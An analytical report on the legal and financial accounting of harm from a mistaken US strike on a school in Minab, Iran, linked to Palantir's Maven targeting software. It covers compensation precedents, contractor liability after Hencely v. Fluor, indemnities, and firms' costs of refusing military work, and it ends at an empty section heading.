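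Aegis gives each aircraft a track number, and the captain knew the airliner's as 4474. The system then linked the airliner to a track from another American ship, USS Sides, and its number changed to 4131. The old number went to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, the crew told him it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the jet, but the airliner was climbing, as the ship's own radar showed. By then the crew believed that a fighter was diving at them.

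The commander of the Sides had already correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not say so because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information than he did.

The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis "was working exceptionally well", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The inquiry blamed stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of data, though it also recommended better display screens. Its finding about Aegis is defensible, because the computer did what its designers intended, but narrow, because the design let an aircraft's number pass to a different aircraft during a fight. Anyone who asks only whether the software malfunctioned will put the software's share of the harm at zero. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci said Iran was mostly to blame for letting a civilian plane fly into a battle, and he disciplined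 nobody.

The Reagan administration wanted to pay the families of those killed on the Iranian jet as an act of compassion, without accepting blame, and some members of Congress threatened to block the payments. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet* (1989) reported that Washington offered $250,000 for each full-time worker killed and $100,000 for each other victim, while insisting that international law did not oblige it to pay. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* reports that the two governments settled in 1996 at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim.

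The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* sets aside $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, which matches those rates exactly if 164 of the victims earned wages and 84 did not. The whole agreement was for $131.8 million. By the American account, the other $70 million settled unrelated banking claims, though people sometimes quote the full amount as compensation for the airliner. Iran's news agency said that $30 million of the money was for the aircraft, which US officials denied.

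At the 1989 rates, compensation for the same 248 people would have totaled $49.4 million. The settlement was 25% higher, but American consumer prices rose by roughly that much in the seven years the families waited for it, so its purchasing power was about the same.

In the agreement, the US expressed "deep regret" but did not admit fault. The two governments declared that the settlement was not a legal precedent, so the Minab families can't cite it in court as a sum they are entitled to. The settlement is still the best evidence of what the US has agreed to pay when a hostile government presses a claim over civilians whom an American crew misidentified.

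### The range for Minab

| Method | Rate per death | Total for 157 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ex gratia, top of the usual range | $5,000 | $785,000 |
| Airliner settlement of 1996 | $300,000 for each of 34 adults, $150,000 for each of 123 children | $28.65 million |
| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | $2.23 billion |

The lowest total is well below the price of one Tomahawk missile, which is roughly $2 million depending on the version and the size of the order. The UN mission found that two munitions hit the school. If both were Tomahawks, the US spent about five times as much on them as it would on paying $5,000 for each person who died there.

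The middle total is probably a little too high because it counts every adult as a wage earner. It is in 1996 dollars, and prices have roughly doubled since then, so the equivalent today is about $60 million.

None of these totals covers the 95 or more people injured, or the school itself. They also count every death, including those that better checking might not have prevented. Under the value-of-a-statistical-life method, the harm from the missing check is about $1.8 billion if an independent check had an 80% chance of stopping the attack, and about $1.1 billion if the chance was 50%. The choice of valuation method changes the estimate much more than this uncertainty does.

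The highest total is meant for estimating how much the Pentagon should have spent on checking its targets. The settlement rates are more useful for estimating what a successful claim might bring. The cost actually paid includes only money that has changed hands, and no American payment to the Minab families is publicly known.

### What the law requires

International law requires states to pay compensation for deaths from unlawful attacks, but not for deaths from lawful ones. Abraham (2019), in *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs*, traces the duty to pay for unlawful harm to the Hague rules on land warfare, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and a set of draft articles on state responsibility. A state that breaks the laws of war and causes a loss owes compensation to the other state, and the victims generally can't bring the claim themselves. Their government may pass the money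 on to them or trade their claim away in a wider deal.

A state owes no compensation for lawful harm. An army may attack a real military target if it expects the civilian losses to be proportionate to the military gain and takes the required precautions. A bystander killed in such an attack loses as much as one killed in a war crime, but the law treats that loss as a misfortune of war. If software that proposes targets leads to more strikes on valid targets, it can therefore increase the harm that nobody has to pay for.

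The UN mission found that the Minab strike was unlawful. If a court with authority over both countries agreed, the US would owe Iran compensation. The families would still depend on the Iranian government to claim the money and pass it on to them.

### The routes open to a victim

Suppose that a parent from Minab tries to recover something without waiting for a settlement between governments. A court in Iran or Europe runs into state immunity, the doctrine that generally stops one country's courts from judging what another country's forces do in war. In an American court, the obstacle is the combatant-activities exception, which bars claims against the US government under its tort claims statute for its forces' combat activities in wartime. Abraham describes the two together as blanket immunity for injuries that states inflict during war. (Suits against the firms that supply the software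 face a separate set of defences.)

Iran is trying these routes anyway. The Iranian state outlet Press TV reports in *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) that the government has submitted evidence on Minab to courts in the US and Europe. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays that report with a toll of 168, though Iran's prosecutor cut the official figure to 156 in April. If the filings use the old number, the defence could easily challenge it.

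Families and survivors also testified at a first civil hearing in Tehran, which Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) covered on 30 November. A judgment there would be easy to win but very hard to collect. AFP's *Iran seeks $290 billion in damages from the US* (2026) quotes a judiciary official as saying that Iranian courts had already awarded that sum for American actions going back decades. Until someone collects the award, it belongs in the account as a claim, because the families still bear the same cost.

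The Foreign Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Second World War, offers an administrative route for compensating foreigners harmed by American military personnel, but it excludes injury and death in combat. The Intercept reports that in 2006 American soldiers accidentally fired mortars and killed three young people, aged 5, 16 and 18. The military classed it as a noncombat accident and paid $35,000 to a relative. The act would have allowed no payment if the same shells had landed during a battle. It would also exclude deaths from a cruise missile aimed at a building on a target list, because that strike is combat even if the list was wrong.

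That leaves ex gratia payments. They need no finding of fault, so unlike court claims based on wrongdoing, they could in principle reach the victims of lawful strikes as well as unlawful ones. Congress has allowed the Pentagon $3 million a year for them, but victims can't apply, and commanders decide whether to offer one. Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told The Intercept that experienced human rights organisations had struggled even to find the right office to write to.

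The Pentagon has used little of the money. In 2019 it made 605 such payments in Afghanistan and six in Iraq, one of them for $131. In 2020, the last year The Intercept covers, it made none anywhere, though it acknowledged killing 23 civilians that year. Paying $5,000 for each of them would have cost $115,000, less than 4% of the fund, and paying the same for all 102 deaths in Airwars' minimum count would have taken 17%, so a shortage of money can't explain the lack of payments. These figures are six years old, and anyone writing an account now should ask the Pentagon for later ones.

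Its 2020 guidance explains the pattern better. It treats the payments as a way to improve relations between American troops and local people, so the test is whether a payment would help the US. In 2007, when more than 165,000 American troops were fighting in Iraq, commanders had good reason to make them. By 2021 only 2,500 were left, mostly inside protected bases. The US accepted responsibility for a 2017 strike in the al-Jadidah district of Mosul that killed between 105 and 141 civilians, but four years later the survivors had received no compensation. By the same test, the families in Minab have almost no chance of being paid, because no American soldiers have to walk through their town.

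Barakat, who lost his arm when US forces attacked the vehicle that Maven had detected near the Baghdadi raid, ran into these limits in 2019. He was a 35-year-old farm labourer with five children. Shabibi recounts that the attack also partly disabled his left hand. The military rejected his claim. It opened its second review, which is still unpublished, after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR.

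At the hypothetical wage of $3,000 a year, with 30 years of work ahead, his lost income alone would be worth about $59,000. If he had died, his family's claim would be $39,000, because it would exclude what he would have spent on his own living costs. A survivor's losses also include medical care and help with daily tasks, so counting only deaths can understate the money that victims lose. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, so Barakat could not ask about it for seven years.

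Adel Al Manthari, a civil servant in Yemen, had much stronger outside evidence. In March 2018 an American missile hit the car carrying him and four cousins. Three of the cousins died at once and the fourth days later. Al Manthari survived with severe burns, a broken hip and a badly damaged hand. The Pentagon called the victims terrorists, but separate investigations by the Associated Press and Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group, found that all five were civilians. Nothing published links targeting software to this strike, but the claims system would have treated him the same way if software had played a part.

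He could no longer walk or work. He went into debt for treatment, and his daughters, aged 8 and 14 at the time of the strike, left school to look after him. Four years later his legs had blackened, a doctor warned him of gangrene, and supporters started an online collection to pay for emergency care. Reprieve, which represented him, had written to the Pentagon asking it to reopen the case and pay for treatment, but after almost a month nobody had acknowledged the letter. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had just told Congress that the Pentagon did not intend to "re-litigate" old cases.

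In an account of this strike, Al Manthari bears the medical debt and his daughters bear the loss of schooling. The donors who paid for his care also bear a cost, but an investigator could easily miss them because they had nothing to do with the war.

### Two families in Mosul and the Dutch exception

The case of Bassim Razzo shows that payments don't measure harm. In 2015, a coalition airstrike based on faulty intelligence hit his house near Mosul and killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. After The New York Times investigated, American officials met him, apologised and offered $15,000, which he refused as an insult. The Netherlands, whose pilot had carried out the strike, later gave him almost €1 million, more than 60 times the American offer for the same four deaths.

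The Dutch also called their payment voluntary and accepted no liability. Razzo's lawyer, Liesbeth Zegveld, told The Intercept that the government wanted to avoid setting a precedent and would have lost in court. She had an interest in saying so, but the size of the payment suggests that the government feared it would lose.

After journalists exposed the Dutch strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija, the Dutch government announced a fund of several million euros for reconstruction. By September 2021, at least 50 residents were still seeking individual compensation. Rebuilding a street helps everyone who lives there, including people who lost nothing, and a man whose son died may benefit no more than his neighbour. An account of the harm should record the fund under property and list the deaths as uncompensated until individuals receive money.

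Britain has done less. Common Dreams, reporting on a joint investigation by Airwars and The Guardian, says Britain has not publicly compensated a single victim of its airstrikes and has no clear process for applying. The investigation identified eight strikes in Iraq and Syria, probably or possibly British, that killed at least 32 civilians. One strike, in Mosul in 2016, killed six-year-old Taiba Younis. Her mother, Enam, has not walked since, and her sister, who was three at the time, still has shrapnel in her skull. The defence ministry would not say whether the strike was British and maintained that there was no evidence of civilian casualties from its strikes, a position that leaves it with no one to compensate.

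British law also requires a claimant to show that the harm was disproportionate to the military gain, which reparations campaigner Mark Lattimer explains is close to impossible without the documents behind the decision. Britain did pay more than £20 million for claims from its ground campaign in Iraq between 2003 and 2009, but nearly all the successful cases concerned abuse in detention. Detainees know which army is holding them, whereas people who are bombed usually don't know which army did it, and each member of a coalition can blame the others. Sahr Muhammedally, who worked on civilian protection for two decades, urged the coalition's members to agree on a joint procedure before the campaign against Islamic State, but they refused.

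In 2021 Britain also set a six-year limit on civil claims over its forces' actions abroad. Under a strict six-year limit, Barakat's deadline to sue would have passed before he learned that software had found his vehicle.

### What governments and taxpayers do bear

Governments don't pay for most of the victims' losses, but a mistaken strike still costs them money. The missiles are the simplest cost to count. Two Tomahawks that hit a school produced no military benefit, so taxpayers lost about $4 million on them.

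The inquiry probably cost less, though the Pentagon has not said how much. If 20 people spent two months on it, at the same invented $200,000 a year each, it cost about $670,000, not far below the total for paying $5,000 per death. Keeping the result secret has prolonged the expense, because each demand for it takes up more official time. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (Associated Press, 2026) noted in July that the US had given no final accounting after more than 120 days. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings later that month.

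Claims can be far more expensive, but the people who made the decision may never bear the cost. Before the airliner settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice advised that the money could come from the Judgment Fund, a standing fund the Treasury uses to pay court judgments and settlements. Paying from that fund would cost taxpayers $61.8 million without reducing the Navy's budget.

Lost cooperation is harder to price. According to AFP, Iranians have also filed suits against Gulf Arab states for letting the US use their territory. Those governments carry some of the legal risk of an American campaign, and they may want something in return the next time the US asks for a base. An investigator could look for changes in basing agreements, overflight permissions and intelligence sharing after the strike. A change would not prove much by itself, since the war gave these governments many other reasons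 to reconsider.

Counting any share of a peace settlement as a cost of the strike would similarly be guesswork. In June the US and Iran signed a memorandum under which Washington and its regional partners would draw up a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction and development. Iran's negotiators clearly had the strike in mind, since they had named their team after the school. But the money is still only a plan, and it is meant for the whole country after a war and decades of sanctions, not as compensation for Minab.

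Retaliation may be the largest cost and the easiest to misattribute. Iran responded to the opening attacks by firing missiles and drones at countries across the region, saying that it was aiming at American and Israeli bases and assets. The opening attacks had also killed Iran's supreme leader, and it would almost certainly have struck back even if the school had not been hit. The investigator should attribute to the Minab school strike only the retaliation that would not have happened without it, which is probably very little for the first weeks of the war. An attack that Iran launched to avenge the school, or volunteers who joined its forces because of the strike, would be better evidence of the strike's effect. Much of the damage would still fall outside the US, on people who live near its bases in the Gulf.

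## Tracing what firms pay, earn and risk

No supplier is publicly known to have paid the families in Minab. Firms can still lose money, staff and customers after a mistaken strike, and a court may someday order one of them to pay. The interface provider, the language model provider and the server owner have different contracts and risks, so the account needs to list each one separately.

| Entry | What to record | A common mistake |
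|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Payments received; orders won or lost after the strike | Treating a contract's ceiling as money received |
| Legal exposure | Claims, defence costs, awards, settlements | Treating an award as paid during an appeal |
| Contractual protection | Indemnities, insurance, liability caps | Assuming that a cap binds the victims |
| Repairs | Work on fixing the product | Counting work that the customer paid for |
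| Staff and customers | Resignations, cancelled contracts | Attributing every departure to the strike |
| Physical risk | Damaged buildings, injured staff, interrupted service | Linking retaliation for a whole war to one strike |

An entry counts as a result of the decision under examination only if it would have been different without that decision. Palantir would have earned about the same from Maven in early 2026 if nobody had hit the school. Its revenue is therefore not a profit from the deaths, though it does show what the company could afford and what it stood to lose.

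### What Palantir has earned

The Maven contract of May 2024 was meant to bring the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). If the Pentagon spends up to the ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion at an even pace, the contract brings in about $260 million a year, or $65 million a quarter. Palantir took in $953 million from the US government in the quarter that ended on 30 September (EconoTimes, 2026, *Jon Tester Says He Has Palantir Advisory Deal*). The contract would account for about 7% of that, so losing it would hurt the company, but Palantir would easily survive.

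There is no public sign that the strike drove customers away. On 27 November, ten weeks after Bloomberg reported that officials blamed overreliance on Maven, Poland bought five years of access for about $300 million, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026). *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) describes the purchase as support for military decision-making. Other governments may have quietly decided against buying, which an investigator could check by looking for abandoned tenders. The most direct commercial gain from the strike probably goes to the maker of the Tomahawk, which earns about $4 million if the Navy replaces the two missiles.

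Palantir has also spent money on its standing in Washington by hiring Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana, as an adviser. Garrett (2026), in *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator as it faces scrutiny*, connects the hire mainly to accusations that the Trump administration uses Palantir's tools to surveil Americans, and EconoTimes mentions lawmakers' questions about the company's immigration technology. Most of Tester's fee should therefore be attributed to disputes over surveillance and immigration rather than to military AI operations.

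Palantir emphasized civilian protection in November, shortly after the midterm elections, which TIME presents as preparation for a divided Washington. That makes the emphasis partly a political expense and partly a sales pitch that could bring in more than it costs. The company could support its message with figures on how many proposed targets its software flags and how many of those turn out to be wrong.

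### From Boyle to Hencely

The US government's immunity doesn't automatically protect its suppliers. Someone who sues a supplier usually relies on state tort law, which is each state's own rules on negligence and defective products. The supplier's main defense is preemption, meaning that federal law displaces those rules.

The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required a hatch that opened outward, so the manufacturer couldn't satisfy both the contract and the duty that the father wanted the court to impose.

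The Supreme Court used the case to set out the government contractor defence, the rule that protects a contractor from suit when it did what the government directed. A supplier of military equipment has to show that

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

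Nobody can sue the government for choosing a particular helicopter design, and the court reasoned that a suit against the manufacturer would indirectly penalise the same choice. The defence generally fails if the government buys a stock model or if its specifications don't cover the feature that caused the harm. In the court's example, a contract specifies how much an air-conditioning unit must cool but not how to build it, so the manufacturer can add a safety feature without breaking the contract.

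Lower courts later developed a much broader protection called "battlefield preemption". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. adopted it in 2009 in *Saleh v. Titan*, a case about the abuse of Iraqis at Abu Ghraib prison, and the Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia and the Carolinas, followed. If a contractor took part in combat activities under military command, these courts blocked state tort claims arising from that work, without requiring the contractor to show that the military had ordered the conduct. This protection suited targeting suppliers well, because their products are used in combat decisions that the military commands.

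The U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection on 22 April 2026, by six votes to three, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Fluor ran services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, under a military policy of hiring as many Afghans as possible. The military screened Ahmad Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him anyway. A Fluor subcontractor employed him in the vehicle yard. Fluor's contract required it to supervise him, and base rules required an escort whenever he left his work site.

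Nayeb checked out tools that he didn't need for his job and used them to build a bomb on the base. On 11 November 2016 he walked unescorted for nearly an hour towards a crowd at a Veterans Day race. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, stopped and tried to question him, Nayeb set off the bomb. The blast killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, whose skull it fractured. Army investigators called Fluor's complacency and poor supervision the main contributing factor.

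Hencely sued under South Carolina law, and the lower courts threw out his claims because of battlefield preemption. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that they had applied preemption too broadly. The combatant-activities exception protects the military's own decisions. At most, it can displace a claim against a contractor when the contractor's conduct can reasonably count as the military's own. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but not to leave Nayeb unsupervised. A claim may therefore go ahead when the government neither ordered nor authorised what the contractor did.

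The ruling sent the case back to the lower courts, where Fluor can still win at trial and owe nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that the decision overrides similar tests used by the D.C. and Third Circuits. Congress could reverse the decision by statute, and it has already passed a law that protects contractors in atomic weapons testing. A supplier's legal exposure could therefore shrink quickly if its lobbyists persuade Congress to act.

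In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone and that state tort law can't intrude on them. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base, which would make commanders testify and lead to disputes over secret documents. He also feared that a contractor facing lawsuits would weigh a commander's instructions against what a jury might think years later.

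For targeting software, Alito's prediction about trials is hard to dismiss. If a Minab family sued a supplier, the supplier would point to the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old data, and the jury would then be judging the military's conduct as well as the software. His argument about contractors under pressure is less persuasive here, because the engineers who decide whether a screen shows the age of a target record do so in an office, often months before a war, and have time to think about it.

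### What the ruling means for targeting software

Three hypothetical cases of the same defect show how the result depends on the contract. In each, the software recommends a target without showing when anyone last confirmed what the building was used for.

In one version, the Pentagon specified every field on the screen and left out the date to reduce clutter. The supplier built exactly that and warned that users might not notice old entries. As with the helicopter hatch, the claim fails under *Boyle*. If the Pentagon had asked only for a screen that showed proposed targets quickly, like the customer who specified only the cooling capacity, *Boyle* would not have protected the supplier from a claim over its own design.

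Whether Maven counts as a stock model would also matter. Albergotti reports that Palantir built Maven on Gotham, a platform the company also sells to police forces and private companies. If a disputed feature came from Gotham unchanged, Palantir would find it harder to argue that the Pentagon had designed it. But years of military requests have presumably altered much of the product, so a court would have to trace the history of that feature.

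In another version, the contract required a warning on any entry that nobody had confirmed for two years, and the supplier shipped an update that disabled the warning. A claim would have its best chance in this version because it is the closest to *Hencely*. But Hencely had an Army report that blamed the contractor. Nothing published shows that Palantir departed from its Maven contract, and the general's findings on Minab remain secret.

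In the last version, the Pentagon specified the screen and the supplier complied, but the supplier knew something the Pentagon didn't, perhaps from its own tests showing that users treated an undated entry as recent. If it kept quiet, it fails the third condition in *Boyle* and loses the defence. The supplier would have a good answer to a complaint only about old entries in the government's database, because the Pentagon already knew it had them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the database in 2020, according to The Decoder.

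The most important evidence in such a case may be what the supplier knew about its users. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances at CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa. They may not have seen staff relying on Maven to find old records before the war, but if any of them did, their emails would show what the company knew. An investigator should ask for support tickets, training material and test reports as well as the contract.

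A supplier that loses the defence can still win the case, because the plaintiff has to prove that the supplier was careless or the product was defective, and that this caused the harm.

### Obstacles for a foreign victim

Hencely was an American soldier with a published Army report. A parent from Minab would have neither advantage.

Secrecy would probably come up early. Even in a suit between private parties, the government can invoke the state-secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. Alito's dissent noted that the government hadn't ruled this out even in *Hencely*, a case about tools and escorts at a base that American forces left in 2021. The government would have far more reason to protect the workings of a system that selects targets in a current war. Without the record of what was on the screen, the family might be unable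 to prove its case, and the supplier might be unable to prove that it followed orders.

Causation would also be difficult to prove. A person approved the attack after the software recommended it, and a court may treat that approval as the real cause. The family could answer that officers' reliance on the recommendation was foreseeable and that the supplier designed the product for that purpose. To succeed, it would need evidence that a different screen would have changed the decision. CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings in the underlying database makes this harder to show, because people who ignored one warning might have ignored another.

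An American court would have little trouble establishing jurisdiction over Palantir, since courts can hear claims against a company where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. A foreign parent company or subcontractor could argue that the court has no power over it. Deciding which law applies would be harder. Many states use the law of the place where the injury happened, which here would be Iran's. The *Hencely* dissent stressed the difficulty of establishing what Afghan law was in 2016, while the majority replied that American courts have long decided cases under foreign law.

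Courts refuse to decide "political questions", disputes that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. After American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued the government, saying that the US had wrongly linked them to terrorism. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the suit in 2010 because it would have had to judge the decision to attack. A court would probably also dismiss a claim that the military should never have hit the school, whoever the defendant was. A claim that a supplier's update removed a required warning has a better chance, because a court could decide it without ruling on the attack.

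The family may also run out of time to sue. Many states allow two or three years for an injury claim. Under a two-year limit, an adult would have to sue by the end of February 2028 unless the court extended the deadline, and the most useful evidence may still be secret then.

One group of foreign victims has beaten a contractor at trial. In *Al Shimari v. CACI*, filed in 2008, Iraqis who had been held at Abu Ghraib sued CACI, a Virginia company that supplied interrogators there. After a first jury couldn't agree, a second awarded three men a total of $42 million in November 2024, made up of $3 million each in compensation and $11 million each in punitive damages. CACI appealed, and the Fourth Circuit heard arguments in September 2025. The award doesn't count as money CACI has paid until the men receive it.

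The Iraqis' legal route would not suit most software claims. They won under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over serious breaches of international law, after a jury found that CACI had conspired in cruel treatment. An engineer who leaves a date off a screen hasn't conspired with anyone, and ordinary carelessness doesn't breach international law. The case is more useful as a guide to the cost of suing, because it took 16 years to reach a verdict, and few families or small law firms could afford a case that long without outside support.

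### Indemnities and liability caps

Even if a victim wins, the government may pay instead of the supplier. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets US agencies indemnify contractors, or promise to cover their liability, for unusually hazardous risks. A standard clause in many cost-reimbursement contracts also requires the government to repay contractors for some liabilities to third parties that insurance doesn't cover, as long as Congress has provided the money. The clause excludes liabilities caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior managers.

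A liability cap limits what the customer can recover from the supplier. Commercial cloud contracts often set it at the fees for the previous 12 months, and many exclude indirect losses. If we assume Poland's Maven contract has such a cap, the Polish government could recover no more than about $60 million from Palantir for a faulty update. Under standard US terms for commercial products, the supplier is also not liable to the government for consequential damages once the government has accepted the goods.

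These caps bind only the customer and the supplier, so they can't reduce the claim of a family in Minab. They mainly prevent the government from recovering its own losses, such as the cost of an inquiry or a diplomatic settlement.

Suppose an American court awards the Minab families the $28.65 million that the airliner settlement's rates would give, and finds the command 90% at fault and the supplier 10%. Alito points out that under South Carolina law a contractor could owe the entire compensation in a case like this, because the military is immune. Other states limit each defendant to its own share. Leaving aside insurance and lawyers' fees, the loss could fall in four ways:

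| Rule | Supplier bears | Taxpayers bear | Families bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier owes everything, no indemnity | $28.65 million | $0 | $0 |
| Supplier owes everything, full indemnity | $0 | $28.65 million | $0 |
| Supplier owes its 10% share, no indemnity | About $2.9 million | $0 | About $25.8 million |
| Court bars the claim | $0 | $0 | $28.65 million |

Under a full indemnity, the government pays for harm that nobody could have sued it for directly. The families are better off, but the supplier has no more financial reason to improve its software than if the court had thrown out the case. Insurance has a similar but weaker effect. The insurer pays the claim and then raises the premium, and the supplier may pass the increase on to the Pentagon in its next contract.

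The effect of these sums also depends on the size of the business. An award of $28.65 million is about 11% of a year's Maven revenue at the ceiling rate, enough for managers to notice. The total based on the value of a statistical life, $2.23 billion, is more than the whole five-year contract. A small supplier that owed that much might go bankrupt, and the families would then bear whatever its assets and insurance didn't cover.

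Investigators should ask for the indemnity and insurance clauses by name, because an agency can release them without disclosing how the software works. Until an agency does so, the Minab account should leave Palantir's protection marked "unknown".

### Who answers for old data

Palantir denied responsibility for Minab, telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". According to Torpey, two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven.

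Of the statement's two claims, the one about the data is convincing. The false label came from a government database, officers had a duty to check it, and a company can't know what stands on every site in Iran. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg's sources couldn't explain why some staff expected Maven to flag old records, and a supplier shouldn't be held responsible for a feature that its customer only assumed existed. If suppliers were liable for every false entry, they might refuse to connect government databases, and analysts would go back to copying data by hand.

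The part about "identifying intelligence deficiencies" is weaker, because Palantir has since added features that do this. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". The features have reportedly caught some anomalies. Adding them doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong before the strike. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. They may admit the repair as evidence that it was feasible, if the defendant denies that it was.

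An account of costs can use the same evidence more freely. An automatic check takes almost no staff time and adds almost no delay. Assuming the same error rate, deaths per wrong strike and catch rate as in the earlier estimate for human review, it would save two or three lives on a day like the first day of the Iran war. The only apparent reason to leave it out is that nobody asked for it.

Maven stored the Minab entry and reportedly also recommended the site. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Palantir's documentation lists target management and AI-enabled planning among the platform's basic capabilities. In public demonstrations, a user can select a target that the software has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike in the same program. The designers of a system that ranks targets also decide whether an entry's age affects its rank.

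Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Software can work as programmed and still be badly designed for its users, especially if its main purpose is to produce as many targets as possible, so the officials' account is a weaker defence of the software than people usually assume.

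The company has been more willing to take some of the credit for the campaign's success. During the war, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, predicted in an interview excerpted by Democracy Now! that people would look back on it as the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by this kind of technology. The company's marketing may have encouraged users to trust the product, and a court could reasonably consider what the company told them, but marketing doesn't create a legal duty to check a database.

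The fairest way to divide responsibility is to separate the content of the data from the way the software handles it. The government should answer for the false label and for failing to verify it. The supplier should answer for hiding an entry's age, presenting one old record as if several sources supported it, or failing to pass on a warning that should have come through its connection to the database. We don't know whether any of these supplier failures happened at Minab, so Palantir's share of the harm could be zero. The evidence that would settle this is in the Pentagon's and Palantir's files.

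The division would be different if the software had invented the information. In September, Torpey described a separate episode in which an analyst's chatbot falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and US forces nearly boarded it. That error could have happened even if every government database was correct. The analyst should still have checked, but the model's supplier couldn't blame old data.

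The new checks enter the Minab account as a repair cost of unknown size. If ten engineers spent six months on them at a hypothetical $300,000 a year each, the checks cost $1.5 million, which Palantir earns from the US government in under four hours. If the Pentagon paid for the work, taxpayers bore the cost and Palantir gained a feature it can sell to other customers. The checks will also make Palantir's present defence harder to use again, since officers now have good reason to expect Maven to detect an old record.

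### The price of refusing

Firms can also lose money by declining military work. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven on the day of the Minab strike, but the company's costly dispute with the Pentagon was over its terms of sale. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could not agree to in good conscience (Fortune, 2026). The government threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and then made a deal with OpenAI for classified work.

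In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the formal label followed on 5 March. Anthropic sued that month. Its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, far more than the Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million. The label could drive away any customer that also worked for the Pentagon.

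A federal judge in California suspended the label in late March. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. The permanent block came in August, and Prior describes it as a finding that the Pentagon's action was illegal and had no basis. Anyone including the dispute in an account should check both sets of proceedings, because a win in one doesn't automatically remove a designation under the other law.

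The billions in losses are one side's forecast in a lawsuit. Anthropic's actual loss is the revenue it would have earned without the label minus what it did earn, and its rapid growth makes the first figure very hard to estimate. Some of the lost revenue went to competitors. If a customer moved a $10 million contract to OpenAI, Anthropic lost $10 million in sales, but the firms together lost only the cost of switching.

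Switching can be expensive for others too. Fortune called the dispute a direct operational threat to Palantir, which had built Claude into its products. Although Palantir had refused nothing, it might have had to replace and retest a model during a war. The Pentagon would have shared that burden. According to the same article, the Pentagon confirmed that Claude had been key to preparing the strikes on Iran, and the two sides in the dispute were reportedly talking again by early March.

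Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 under pressure from its own staff rather than the government. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, Democracy Now! reports, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Internal emails leaked that year showed that Google had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, almost exactly what Palantir's contract now allows. Google could afford to lose that much. Staying would also have hurt retention and recruitment, but nobody has measured by how much.

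In September 2025 Microsoft took a narrower step and disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other Israeli defence business, so its direct loss was probably small. The intelligence unit reportedly planned to move the data to another cloud provider. If it did, the people whose calls it had recorded gained very little from Microsoft's decision.

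The three cases differ too much to give a standard price for refusing. Google walked away from a small contract when the Pentagon had other suppliers, while Anthropic set conditions on a model that commanders were already using. In each case, the refusing firm's loss becomes another firm's revenue. Measuring the cost of refusal therefore requires figures for both the firm and the industry, because the firm's loss alone overstates the cost to the industry, and the industry total hides how much a single company stands to lose.

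### Data centres under attack

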